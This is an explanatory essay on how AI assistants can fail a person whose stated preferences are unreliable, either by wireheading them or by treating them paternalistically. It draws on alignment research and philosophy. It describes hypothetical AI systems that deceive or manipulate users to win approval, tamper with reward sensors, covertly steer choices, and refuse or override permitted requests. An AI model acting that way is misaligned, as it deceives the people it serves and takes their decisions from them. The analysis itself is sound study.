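# Wireheading and paternalism: two ways an AI can fail a person whose stated preferences it cannot trust

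## Why an AI cannot simply do what a person says they want

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act in line with what people want, value or need. Much of it deals with whole populations and very powerful systems, but the central difficulty already appears when one assistant serves one person. For most requests, the assistant can do well enough by satisfying the person's stated preferences, meaning what they say they want in a request, a rating or an answer to a question. This approach fails when the person's statements contradict each other, rest on a mistake, or result partly from the assistant's own influence.

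In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. Whatever the assistant does now, it goes against something Alice sincerely asked for.

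In Carroll and colleagues' next version of the story, training rewarded Alice's assistant for her future satisfaction. Soothing her health worries turned out to satisfy her more than continually urging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. She keeps eating unhealthy meals without guilt and is truly satisfied, which means the assistant did well if its job was to get her to report satisfaction. At the start, Alice would have been horrified and called this manipulation, but by the end she endorses it.

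### Six things the assistant could aim at

"Serving Alice" can mean at least six different things, and they give different answers when she asks for fast food.

| Target | What the assistant tries to do | What happens when Alice asks for fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Carry out her words as given | Her two orders conflict, so someone must add a rule; "the latest order wins" gets her the burger |
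| Intentions | Do what she meant by her words | It probably refuses, since she meant her first request for moments like this, unless she now means to cancel it for good |
| Revealed preferences | Give her what her choices suggest she wants | It orders, if fast food is what she usually buys |
| Idealised preferences | Give her what she would want with full information and clear reasoning | It depends on the medical facts: one burger a month may not matter, or may matter a great deal |
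| Interests | Do what is in fact good for her, whether or not she wants it | It leans towards refusing, but has to weigh her health against her enjoyment and independence |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | It may well order, out of respect for her freedom, but it may not lull her with false comfort |

Few people want an assistant that takes instructions literally. If it took Alice's first request literally, it would refuse to order a birthday cake for her nephew. Developers now want models to look beyond the wording of a request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for models that understand human intentions and values, so that they can use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Understanding Alice's intentions would let an assistant order the cake, but it would help less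 with the conflict between her two requests, because she meant both.

Revealed preferences look more scientific, since anyone can check what Alice bought. The trouble is that very different preferences can produce the same purchases. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the choice model that machine learning researchers use most often. It makes the probability of a choice *c* depend on its expected utility, E[*U*(*c*)], a number for how much the person can expect to get out of it:

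P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[*U*(*c*)])

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose Alice picks fast food over salad on three evenings out of four. Fast food is then three times as likely as salad, so β multiplied by the difference in utility must equal the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Her purchases determine only that product. She could like fast food mildly and follow that preference reliably, or like it strongly and follow it erratically. If β can be negative, she could also prefer salad and systematically act against that preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a built-in bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out such readings. The assistant needs to know whether Alice's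 habit expresses her wishes or defeats them, but it cannot work this out from her order history without further assumptions about how she errs.

Alice's idealised preferences and her interests can both differ from what she habitually chooses. Idealised preferences are still her own, though, and a perfectly informed Alice might prefer burgers and a shorter life. An assistant that serves her interests could treat that preference as a mistake, but it would need a theory of what is good for her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) sets out three such theories, which lead to different conclusions about the soothed Alice. Under hedonism, only pleasure and pain count, so she is doing well until she falls ill. Under desire theories, her good lies in getting what she wants, so the answer depends on whether her wishes before or after the soothing matter. Under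 objective list theories, certain things are good for a person however she feels about them. If health is on the list, the assistant has harmed her, but then somebody has to defend the list and their right to draw it up.

Values include Alice's welfare, but also how the assistant may treat her and what it owes to other people. They can also combine the other targets, for instance by letting her direct the assistant within fixed limits. Someone then has to choose the principles, and people disagree about those too.

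### Treating what people say as evidence

None of the last three targets is easy to write into a program. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes the usual response. When a task is too complex to program by hand, as winning at Go was, engineers build a machine that learns it, and the same approach might work for human values. This is called value learning, and it means designing an AI to infer what to pursue from evidence about people instead of giving it a fixed written goal.

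Petersen explains the idea with an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the page in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of realising whatever the page describes. The AI cannot read the page, but it can study the author. It considers many guesses at once, with perhaps 3% confidence in one description of the author's values and 17% in another, and ranks outcomes by averaging across the guesses, weighted by its confidence in each. Learning changes its beliefs about the goal without changing the goal itself. Not knowing what the page says also makes the AI careful, because the values on it probably rule out harming people.

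In this picture, Alice's words are evidence of what is in the envelope. Petersen gives people's self-reports "defeasible" weight, meaning that they count but other evidence can outweigh them. Alice's requests in January and March and the orders in between are all evidence, but none of them is conclusive alone.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives an example that shows why it matters whether an AI treats a person's approval as its goal or as evidence of what they want. A person has a friend who must go into hiding. The person's AI system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on making the person's life nicer. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe. The person trusts the report, so they may well be happier if the system abandons the friend, though hardly anyone would choose this if they knew the facts. Abandoning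 the friend is the better plan for a system whose goal is approval. A value learner with a decent model of the person can work out that the approval depends on a false report and so is not evidence in favour of abandoning the friend.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an AI's answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers train the AI to score well on those predictions. Many describe this as aligning the AI with human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the raters are mostly judging how well an answer meets some standard, such as truthfulness or following the instructions, rather than saying what they want for themselves. In their view, the machine learns an approximation of that standard from the verdicts.

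Value learning does not determine which of the six targets a system should learn. It also needs an account of the errors in people's statements, since a system that misinterprets those errors will misinterpret the goal. Petersen sees a further risk that a system that revises its own idea of the goal will be under pressure to drift towards versions that are easy to satisfy.

### Four ways a stated preference can mislead

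The simplest way a stated preference can go wrong is that the person lacks information. A man on a statin asks for a week of breakfasts built around grapefruit, unaware that grapefruit can interfere with some statins. The assistant can just tell him. Ratings of an AI's answers are harder to correct because the rater often doesn't know that anything is missing. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes how people say they want an AI that gets its facts right, but favour particular answers that feel right given their existing beliefs. A system that learns from those judgments will repeat the raters' misconceptions, despite their stated wish for accuracy. One remedy is to ask people what they would prefer if a given belief turned out to be false. The paper calls this a real but partial improvement, since a person's existing beliefs can influence that answer too.

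People also state different preferences at different times. A traveller grumbles in messages home on most days of a walking holiday, then tells her assistant that it was the best trip in years and asks it to book the same again. She is sincere both times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the finding that people's stated preferences about an experience can vary with when someone asks. They also distinguish several reasons why preferences change, which affect what the assistant should do. The traveller's later statement deserves more weight if she has learned something about herself, but not if her tastes have merely drifted.

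A milder version of the same conflict arises in ordinary chatbot use. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of users who prefer a quick answer to real understanding. A student might do this the night before an exam and regret it during the exam. Gabriel and colleagues consider how to balance short-term wishes against long-term well-being one of the most important open questions in the design of assistants. They add that developers can have commercial reasons to favour the short term.

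Some people want little because they have learned to expect little. An old man whose village lost its bus service tells his assistant that he is happy staying in and never cared much for town. An assistant that takes him at his word will never mention the new minibus that runs on request. Philosophers call his an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to poor or limited options. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have both written about such preferences. Petersen illustrates the idea with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they were sour. He calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the fox changes his desire to fit the world instead of changing his beliefs to fit his desire. But an assistant should not discount every preference of this kind. A runner with ruined knees who comes to love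 swimming has also adjusted to her limits, and nobody should tell her that she really wants to run.

The last source of error is the assistant itself. Suppose someone lets an assistant choose their morning news, and it leads with whatever made them angriest the day before, because they read those stories to the end. After three months it asks what they want to see, and they ask for more of the same. They mean it, but the assistant helped create that preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction as well as revealing them, so the system helps produce the signals that its designers built it to optimise. Gabriel and colleagues warn that in a long relationship it may become hard to tell whether an assistant has improved its user's life or the user has adapted to the assistant.

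Human helpers also have to deal with ignorance, changes of mind and resignation in the people they help, but more evidence usually improves their guesses about what those people want. Influence by the assistant is a worse problem, because more evidence of the same kind only reflects more of that influence. The assistant may also have an incentive to influence the person. Soares observes that if a system rates outcomes by how well they satisfy its operator, actions that make the operator's preferences easier to fulfil can rank near the top. This happened to Alice in the second story. Forbidding the system to affect people would not solve the problem, because any question it asks to clear up a doubt will affect the person who answers.

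If an AI makes a person's reported satisfaction its goal even though those reports can't be trusted, it may wirehead the person by producing the signs of satisfaction without the things they normally indicate. If it instead sets aside what the person says and acts on its own estimate of what is good for them, it risks paternalism, which is interfering with someone's choices without their consent for their own good.

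## What it means to wirehead a person

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, wanted to know whether animals would seek or avoid a mild electric current in particular parts of the brain. One of his electrodes missed its target. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes his account of what happened next. The rat kept returning to the corner where Olds had switched on the current, and he found that he could steer it almost anywhere by giving it another small shock for each step. He then withheld its food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms, where it would receive the current halfway along one of them. The rat ran to the halfway point, stopped there, and never went on to the food.

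Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would press a lever when the only reward was a brief electrical pulse to the brain. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) described a rat that stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats tolerated more painful foot shocks to reach the stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would tolerate to reach food. But rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down considerably once they could press all day.

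The novelist Larry Niven took up the idea in 1969 and called people addicted to such a current "wireheads". AI researchers later borrowed the word for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal. A reinforcement learner is a program that learns to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine one that plays chess and receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program will try to win, but a sufficiently capable one could alter its sensors to report 1 whatever happens on the board.

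### When the person is the sensor

The chess program tampers with its own equipment, and its owner loses only some games of chess. If the reward instead comes from a person who approves or disapproves of what the program does, the program can manipulate that person rather than tamper with its sensors. The person's approval is then real, and inspecting the machine would reveal no fault.

*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a test for the incentive to wirehead people, using a deliberately dull example, a system that picks out the 9s from pictures of handwritten digits. People correct its mistakes, and it uses the corrections to update its estimate of what it should do. Suppose the system had a magic button that could rewrite human brains. If pressing the button would raise its expected score, the design has a flaw. The system can have this flaw without having any goals about people, because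 they enter its calculations only as the source of its corrections.

Pressing the button would wirehead those people, because they would show the signs of satisfaction (pleasure, approval, contentment) without the things those signs normally indicate. An AI could do this to Alice in at least three ways.

- **Direct stimulation.** It could act on her feelings themselves, with an electrode or a drug that keeps her content whatever her test results.
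- **False belief.** It could tell her that her test results are normal. The system that abandoned its owner's friend and reported the friend safe took this route.
- **Changed desire.** It could bring her to stop caring about her health. The assistant that soothed her did something close to this, though if it also led her to think the burgers were harmless, it used false belief as well.

Petersen contrasts wishful thinking, which produces a false belief, with the fox's "thinkful wishing," which changes a desire. He treats wireheading as an extreme form of wishful thinking. That description fits a reinforcement learner, because its reward signal is its information about how well things are going. It fits a rat with an electrode in its brain less well, since the rat need not believe that it has eaten.

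A false belief is easier to discover than a changed desire. If Alice is content because of a false belief, showing her the real test results will end her contentment, and she will probably say that the assistant deceived her. If the assistant has changed what she wants, she can read every result and stay content. Asking whether she would still approve if she knew the facts therefore reveals the false belief but can miss the changed desire.

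### Why learning values does not remove the incentive

Since a value learner treats approval only as evidence, it might seem to have no reason to fake it. Everitt and Hutter show that it can have one. In their example, a chess program can reach a neutral position or lose, and it is unsure what its owner wants. It has two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Initial confidence | Value of a neutral position | Value of a loss |
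|---|---|---|---|
| The owner wants it not to lose (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| The owner wants it to lose (false) | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

If the program plays for the neutral position, it scores 0 under both hypotheses. Suppose instead that it loses on purpose and jams its sensor so that the reward always reads +1. Only the false hypothesis predicts a reward of +1 after a loss, so by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, its confidence in that hypothesis becomes

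(1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1.

The program is now certain that its owner wanted it to lose, and by that standard it has scored 1. It can predict this before it moves, so it prefers to lose. Everitt and Hutter describe this as steering the evidence towards a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that is easier to satisfy.

Their remedy lets the program take an action only if two predictions of the reward it will see agree for every outcome the action could lead to. One prediction comes from the program's model of the world, which includes its own sensors, and the other from its current beliefs about what the owner wants. After a loss with a jammed sensor, a reading of +1 has probability 1 under the model of the world but only 1/3 under the beliefs about the owner, so the program has to rule this plan out. Everitt and Hutter prove that a program restricted in this way values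 actions by its present beliefs about the owner. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (+1) = −1/3, which is worse than the 0 for the neutral position.

The program can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare it to someone wondering whether there is milk in the fridge. Seeing milk should change that person's estimate, but deciding to look should not, and holding a picture of milk in front of their own eyes is cheating. With this method, designers don't have to list every form of cheating in advance. In a small simulation with 20 possible states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a rigged sensor, while under most settings the restricted program had only honest states to choose from.

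The proof covers a program that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensors are accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in general. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests a related remedy, in which the system plans with a model of its future corrections that omits its own influence on them. The model would be wrong, but it would remove the system's reason to press the magic button. The post concedes that value learners of this kind are computationally unrealistic and hard to approximate.

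Either remedy is also hard to apply to Alice. In Everitt and Hutter's model, the owner has one fixed set of wants and always judges outcomes correctly by them, so errors arise only between the owner's verdict and the program. The model fits reasonably well if the assistant lies to Alice, because her mistaken approval resembles a faulty reading. But if the assistant has changed what she wants, her approval is an accurate reading of her new wants. To treat it as a fault, the designer must already have decided that her earlier wants were the true ones.

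### The experience machine

Hedonists, for whom only pleasure and pain count, have reason to doubt that wireheading is bad for the person. The best-known case against them is a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974, in which a machine can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, and it feels to you as though you are writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, you enter for life and forget that you did so. This is wireheading by the definition above, since direct stimulation and false belief together make you proud of a novel you never wrote.

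If hedonism were true, plugging into the experience machine would be the better choice for almost anyone. Yet in a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% of respondents refused. Critics of hedonism argue that the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us in itself.

Desire theories do better here if they require that the person actually gets what they want. In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) considers someone who strongly wants not to be deceived. A deception they never discover is not bad for them if only the felt quality of a life counts, but it is if all their desires about their own life count. Most of us want to live in the real world, so on this kind of theory the machine would be bad for most of us. But the same theory implies that the minority who want to plug in would be better off inside, which many people also find hard to accept.

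Hedonists reply that the refusals have other causes. Weijers judged that about a third of the people who refused were ignoring the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to their families, which bear more on what they ought to do than on what would be good for them. The reply with the most evidence appeals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard reversed the story, telling people that they were already in a machine and could leave it. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87% preferred to stay when their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50% when they were really a millionaire in Monaco. If people valued reality above pleasant illusion, far more should have chosen Monaco.

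Preferring to keep one's current life is not always irrational. According to *Experience machine experiments*, Basil Smith has argued that people may be reluctant to give up their existing relationships, which is a sensible concern for their own good. Weijers tried to avoid this problem by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has already spent half his life in an experience machine and half outside. Of 82 people, 54.5% thought Boris should choose the machine.

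Rowland points out that Weijers made Boris's life in the machine much more enjoyable than his real one. Someone could think that reality matters and still judge that this much extra pleasure matters more. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland offered no option for "equally good". But Rowland did ask for explanations, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. Rowland's version still has a weakness. Choosing reality gives up no pleasure when the two lives are equally happy, so even someone nearly convinced of hedonism might choose it to be safe.

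Status quo bias probably inflates the refusals of Nozick's original machine. The surveys still suggest that most people give reality some weight, but they don't show that it outweighs a large gain in pleasure. How the pleasure is produced also seems to matter. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how life feels but leaves perception intact, the share accepting rose from 29% to 53%. Part of the increase may be due to pills being familiar, and part to many people objecting more to false belief than to direct stimulation.

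### A drug that creates the desire it satisfies

In Parfit's own example, someone offers, without deceiving you, to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day goes on as before.

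A simple desire-satisfaction theory adds up a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the unfulfilled ones. Suppose you are addicted to a drug and take it every morning to satisfy your craving. If your wish not to be an addict counts for 100 and each craving for 10, then from the eleventh morning on, the theory implies that the drug has improved your life. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. Hedonists avoid this problem because they can say that the drug adds no pleasure and so no benefit.

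Parfit shows that a desire theory can't solve this problem by ignoring desires that a person would rather not have. Someone in great pain intensely wants it to stop and would rather not have that desire, so a theory that ignored such desires would imply that great pain isn't bad for them. Parfit prefers to count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life, or a large part of it, considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured, so the global theory implies that the drug harms you.

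It makes sense to count the drug case as wireheading by changed desire, even though the addict gets what they want each morning. A satisfied desire normally indicates that something has gone well for a person in a way they cared about, but here the supplier planted the desire in order to satisfy it. Counting the case as wireheading means that "the things those signs normally track", in the definition, can't just be the fulfilment of whatever desires a person currently has.

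Parfit's global theory works because the addict goes on regretting the addiction, but a more thorough drug would remove the regret. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, their goals and the people they love, and leaves them more satisfied over their lifetime, even as measured by fulfilled preferences. It argues that taking the pill could still be worse for someone who would prefer to honour their present attachments. After the pill, however, their global preferences may favour the new life, and anyone applying the global theory would then need a further reason to favour the old attachments.

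### Do electrode users enjoy it?

Parfit's addict craves something that gives no pleasure, and the same may be true of Olds's rats. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, which is being drawn to something and working to get it, from liking, which is the pleasure of having it. *Seeking motivation and reward* describes how researchers first took the rats' lever-pressing as a sign of pleasure and later doubted that interpretation. The same stimulation makes animals move forward, sniff, explore and work harder for other rewards, as they do when they are looking for something. Olds had seen similar behavior in 1958, when rats responded to their first shock by sniffing in every corner and handling whatever was in their way until they stepped on the pedal again.

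The rats clearly wanted the current, but it is much less certain that they liked it. A strong craving without pleasure would produce just as many presses, and whether they liked it could depend on which part of the brain was stimulated. If it is possible to want something this much without liking it, then some wireheading is bad by the hedonist's standard too, because it leaves a person endlessly seeking something they don't enjoy. An assistant that measured satisfaction by how often someone came back would count such a person as satisfied.

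### Comfort, entertainment and therapy

A pleasure can come without a corresponding achievement and not be wireheading. Otherwise, an assistant could hardly recommend a film. Tomasik (2014) passes on a friend's suggestion that society as a whole is moving towards wireheading, with junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control. These pleasures are wireheading by the standard of evolution, since they no longer promote survival or reproduction as they once did. But few people care about maximising their descendants, and a person's signs of satisfaction normally track things that matter to that person. Someone who cries at a film knows that nobody has died, and has got the moving story they wanted.

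Comfort is harder to separate from wireheading because it often makes someone feel better about a fact that stays the same. A friend who sits with a widow after the funeral eases her grief without pretending that her husband is alive. If Alice had an incurable illness and had done all she could, soothing her might be the kindest thing to do. In the original story, though, her worry was useful because it concerned a risk she could reduce, and the assistant removed the worry but left the risk. Similarly, painkillers are good for a patient whose dentist is treating an abscess, but dangerous for one who feels so much better that he never sees the dentist.

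Therapy can use the same brain circuits as Olds's experiments. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes the rat at its lever as a mirror image of depression. A depressed patient struggles to find motivation for things that used to be rewarding, while the rat has too much and chooses the current over food and water. Doctors have used deep brain stimulation to relieve depression that resisted other treatments. When this works as intended, the patient regains an interest in friends, work and meals and can still be upset by bad news, whereas the rat's electrode took the place of its food. Some cases will fall in between, such as a treatment that lifts a patient's mood but also makes him indifferent to his debts.

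### Wireheading on request

Nozick's machine differs from Alice's assistant in that the person asks for it. Tomasik distinguishes between a machine judging an action by the values it has before acting and judging it by the values it will have afterwards. A machine that uses the later values can choose an action that rewrites them to give the highest possible score, while one that uses the earlier values will usually count that rewriting as a loss.

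Someone who knowingly enters the experience machine approves of it by the values they have beforehand, whereas Alice approved of the soothing only afterwards. A system that maximises her future approval may never seek her approval beforehand, so it can wirehead her without anyone having decided that it should. Asking to be wireheaded doesn't make the resulting satisfaction any more genuine, since someone who uses the machine to experience writing a novel still hasn't written one. But the request does change the objection, because the assistant is no longer acting without the person's knowledge.

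The timing of a request also matters. Parfit's addict would ask for an injection every morning, but an assistant that had caused the addiction could not cite those requests as its justification. Some patients with brain implants ask their doctors to turn up the stimulation. Their requests deserve more respect, and a doctor who refuses for the patient's own good has to explain what gives them the right to decide.

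## What counts as paternalism when the helper is an AI

A doctor who refuses to turn up a patient's brain stimulation for the patient's own good may be acting paternalistically, and so may an assistant that refuses to order Alice a burger. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

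1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. That person has not consented to it.
3. The party does it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

The condition about consent covers acting without a person's knowledge as well as overriding their objections, because someone who doesn't know what is happening has neither agreed nor refused. This matters for assistants that work in the background. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) notes that AI systems increasingly act for people who are often unaware of it.

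The motive condition excludes many refusals. An assistant that won't explain how to culture a dangerous virus is protecting other people, and one that won't recommend shares may be protecting its developer from lawsuits. Neither refusal is paternalistic. But many refusals have mixed motives, and Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong.

It is also unclear whether an AI believes anything, but its developer's reasons can still make a policy paternalistic. If a company trains its assistant to withhold calorie counts because the company thinks users are better off without them, the policy is paternalistic whatever goes on inside the model. Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, gives an account that doesn't depend on motive. He argues that paternalism is objectionable because it implies that the other person can't judge well for themselves, so it wrongs them in the way an insult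 does. A lecture from a chatbot can carry that implication even if the chatbot has no beliefs.

### Refusing, warning, delaying and steering

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues that current approaches to alignment treat these situations as a choice between safety and autonomy, and leave the responses in between largely unspecified. Suppose Tom, an experienced hillwalker, asks his assistant to book a solo winter climb, and the assistant estimates that the climb is too dangerous for him. The assistant could respond in at least five ways.

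| Response | Example | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | It tells Tom that it won't book the climb, for his own safety | Paternalistic if this really limits what he can do |
| Warning | It tells him how many people have died on the route, then books it | Honest disagreement, if the warning is accurate |
| Delaying | It holds the booking until tomorrow in case he changes his mind | Mildly paternalistic, unless he agreed to waiting periods in advance |
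| Steering covertly | It puts safer trips at the top of the results without telling him why | Manipulative if it works only because he doesn't notice, and then paternalistic too |
| Pursuing an inferred goal | It decides that he is really lonely and books him a group walk instead | Paternalistic, and also deceptive if it hides the switch |

A warning gives Tom a reason and leaves the decision to him. Dworkin says the same of cigarette warning labels, which interfere with nobody's liberty or autonomy. Still, an assistant can steer people with true statements. People are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive than if told that 10% die. An assistant that picked the more frightening wording whenever it disapproved of a plan would be relying on this effect of wording.

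The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "nudge" for a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing what it costs. They call their programme "libertarian paternalism". Dworkin thinks "benevolence" would describe it equally well, since many nudges interfere with nobody. But he takes seriously the view that a hidden nudge limits someone's autonomy if, on learning of it, they would reject its influence and it would stop working. By that test, reordering Tom's results is manipulative if he would scroll straight down to the climb on finding out, and harmless if he wouldn't mind.

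An assistant may lose little by being open about its nudges. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect. But users' complaints are a poor guide to which nudges are manipulative. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people on the left and the right objected to nudges mainly when the examples served the other side's politics.

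Manipulation depends on method, whereas paternalism depends on purpose and consent, so either can occur without the other. If the assistant moves the climb down the list because a hotel chain has paid for the top spot, it manipulates Tom without any concern for his good. If it openly refuses to book the climb, it may be paternalistic, but it isn't manipulating him.

A gentle method can be as objectionable as a forceful one, or more so. Cornell compares two husbands of a woman who works too much and admits it. One clears her diary, rents a sailing boat, turns up at her office on a Friday and pulls her to the door over her meek protests. The other always respects her decisions, but he hides her phone where she will forget it, has their daughter ring to say she misses her, and sometimes fails to pass on work messages. Cornell finds the second husband's conduct worse, though it involves less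 force. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the second husband also conceals things and never stops. But an assistant that steers someone every day is more like the second husband than the first.

Acting on an inferred goal can help a person who sees the inference first. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from how they use their devices, and an agent, DAWN, that acts on those insights. DAWN produced its results autonomously from start to finish. The paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism, adds that AI systems often present subjective judgements as authoritative, and suggests letting users edit what the agent proposes. If Tom's assistant books the group walk without first asking whether he might enjoy some company, it replaces his request with its own reading of him and gives him no chance to say no.

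### Mistaken means and mistaken ends

Soft paternalists accept interference only when it is needed to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him, a soft paternalist would hold him back, find out whether he knows about it, and then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew.

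Mill's case depends on a language barrier, but an assistant is already talking to Tom in whatever language he likes. Soft paternalism therefore seldom permits it to do more than warn him and perhaps ask whether he has understood. It would permit more if Tom were drunk or having a psychotic episode, because hearing the facts might not be enough to make his choice voluntary.

Paternalists also differ in what they try to correct. Weak paternalists interfere only with means likely to defeat a person's own ends, while strong paternalists also override ends they consider mistaken. In Dworkin's illustration, a weak paternalist may restrain someone who jumps from a window believing he will float to the ground, but not someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. The man on a statin who wanted grapefruit for breakfast was mistaken about the means, assuming he also wanted his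 medicine to work safely. Tom's case is harder to classify, because he and the assistant may agree that the summit is worth reaching and that one climber in a thousand dies on the route, but disagree about whether to accept that risk. If so, overruling him means replacing his values, even if the assistant describes it as correcting an error about safety.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build their account of justified paternalism around this distinction. They separate a person's considered life plan, the goals and values that make up a good life in that person's own eyes, from passing preferences that may conflict with it. In their main example, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but absent-mindedly steps onto a downtown train, and the other drags them off. London and Heidari consider this justified because it meets four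 conditions:

1. The helper knows what the person would choose if they were well informed and thinking carefully about their own values.
2. The person is ignorant of some fact that would change their choice.
3. The helper can't inform them in time.
4. The burden of the interference doesn't outweigh the risk it averts. Stopping the whole train would fail this condition.

The paternalism is unjustified if any of these is not met. A car that brakes for a distracted driver can meet all four. Tom's assistant doesn't meet the third, even if it has seen an avalanche report that he hasn't, because it can show him the report.

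London and Heidari also describe someone who buys a monitoring system for an older relative and receives reports on what the relative does. The buyer values safety above privacy, but the relative may value privacy more. The system can then work as designed, and even make the relative safer, while serving the buyer's idea of a good life rather than the relative's. The relative may agree only out of fear of losing the buyer's help, which would make the arrangement coercive.

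### When declining to help interferes with someone

If Tom can book the climb himself in five minutes, an assistant that declines to do it has hardly limited his freedom. Dworkin mentions a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, who is to spend it in the first child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to see how the father interfered. Similarly, Tom has no obvious claim to his assistant's help unless he has paid for a service that promised it.

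He might reply that he would have more options if the assistant helped, but that argument would apply to any refusal to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* makes a parallel point about harm. Someone who doesn't give you all their savings leaves you worse off than if they had, but they haven't harmed you. Whether someone is worse off depends on the baseline for comparison, and that baseline needs independent justification.

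London and Heidari compare the options a person has before and after an interaction. Let *Q* be the ways of living open to the person beforehand and *Q*′ those open afterwards. The function *v* scores each way of living against each of the person's life goals separately, and *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of options that no other option beats on those scores. An interaction is permissible only if

for every *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), there is some *b*′ in *Q*′ with *v*(*b*′) ⪰ *v*(*b*).

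So for each of the person's best options, an option at least as good must remain. Each goal is scored separately, so "at least as good" means as good on every goal, and extra safety can't make up for Tom losing the mountains. A refusal that delays him by five minutes passes this test.

Dependence can change the result. London and Heidari point out that once people rely on an AI system for something critical to their freedom or life plans, they become vulnerable to its failures, so ordinary interactions have high stakes. Suppose Tom is blind and can only book through his assistant, or the few companies whose assistants can make bookings all follow the same safety policy. If his assistant refuses, Tom can't book the climb. The same is true if the older ways of booking disappeared because everyone switched to assistants. We should then compare Tom's options with those he had before he and everyone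 else came to depend on these systems. A developer who says that users can always go elsewhere needs to check that other options exist and that users can use them.

People can also come to depend on an assistant's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, describes a pattern in which Claude told people what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, drug use and careers, in conversations that could exceed 200 exchanges. Users kept asking whether things were okay and often adopted its standards as their own. Because they asked for these verdicts, this probably isn't paternalism in Dworkin's sense, which requires acting without the person's consent. But the more someone relies on such verdicts, the more a refusal or a disapproving remark will restrict them in practice.

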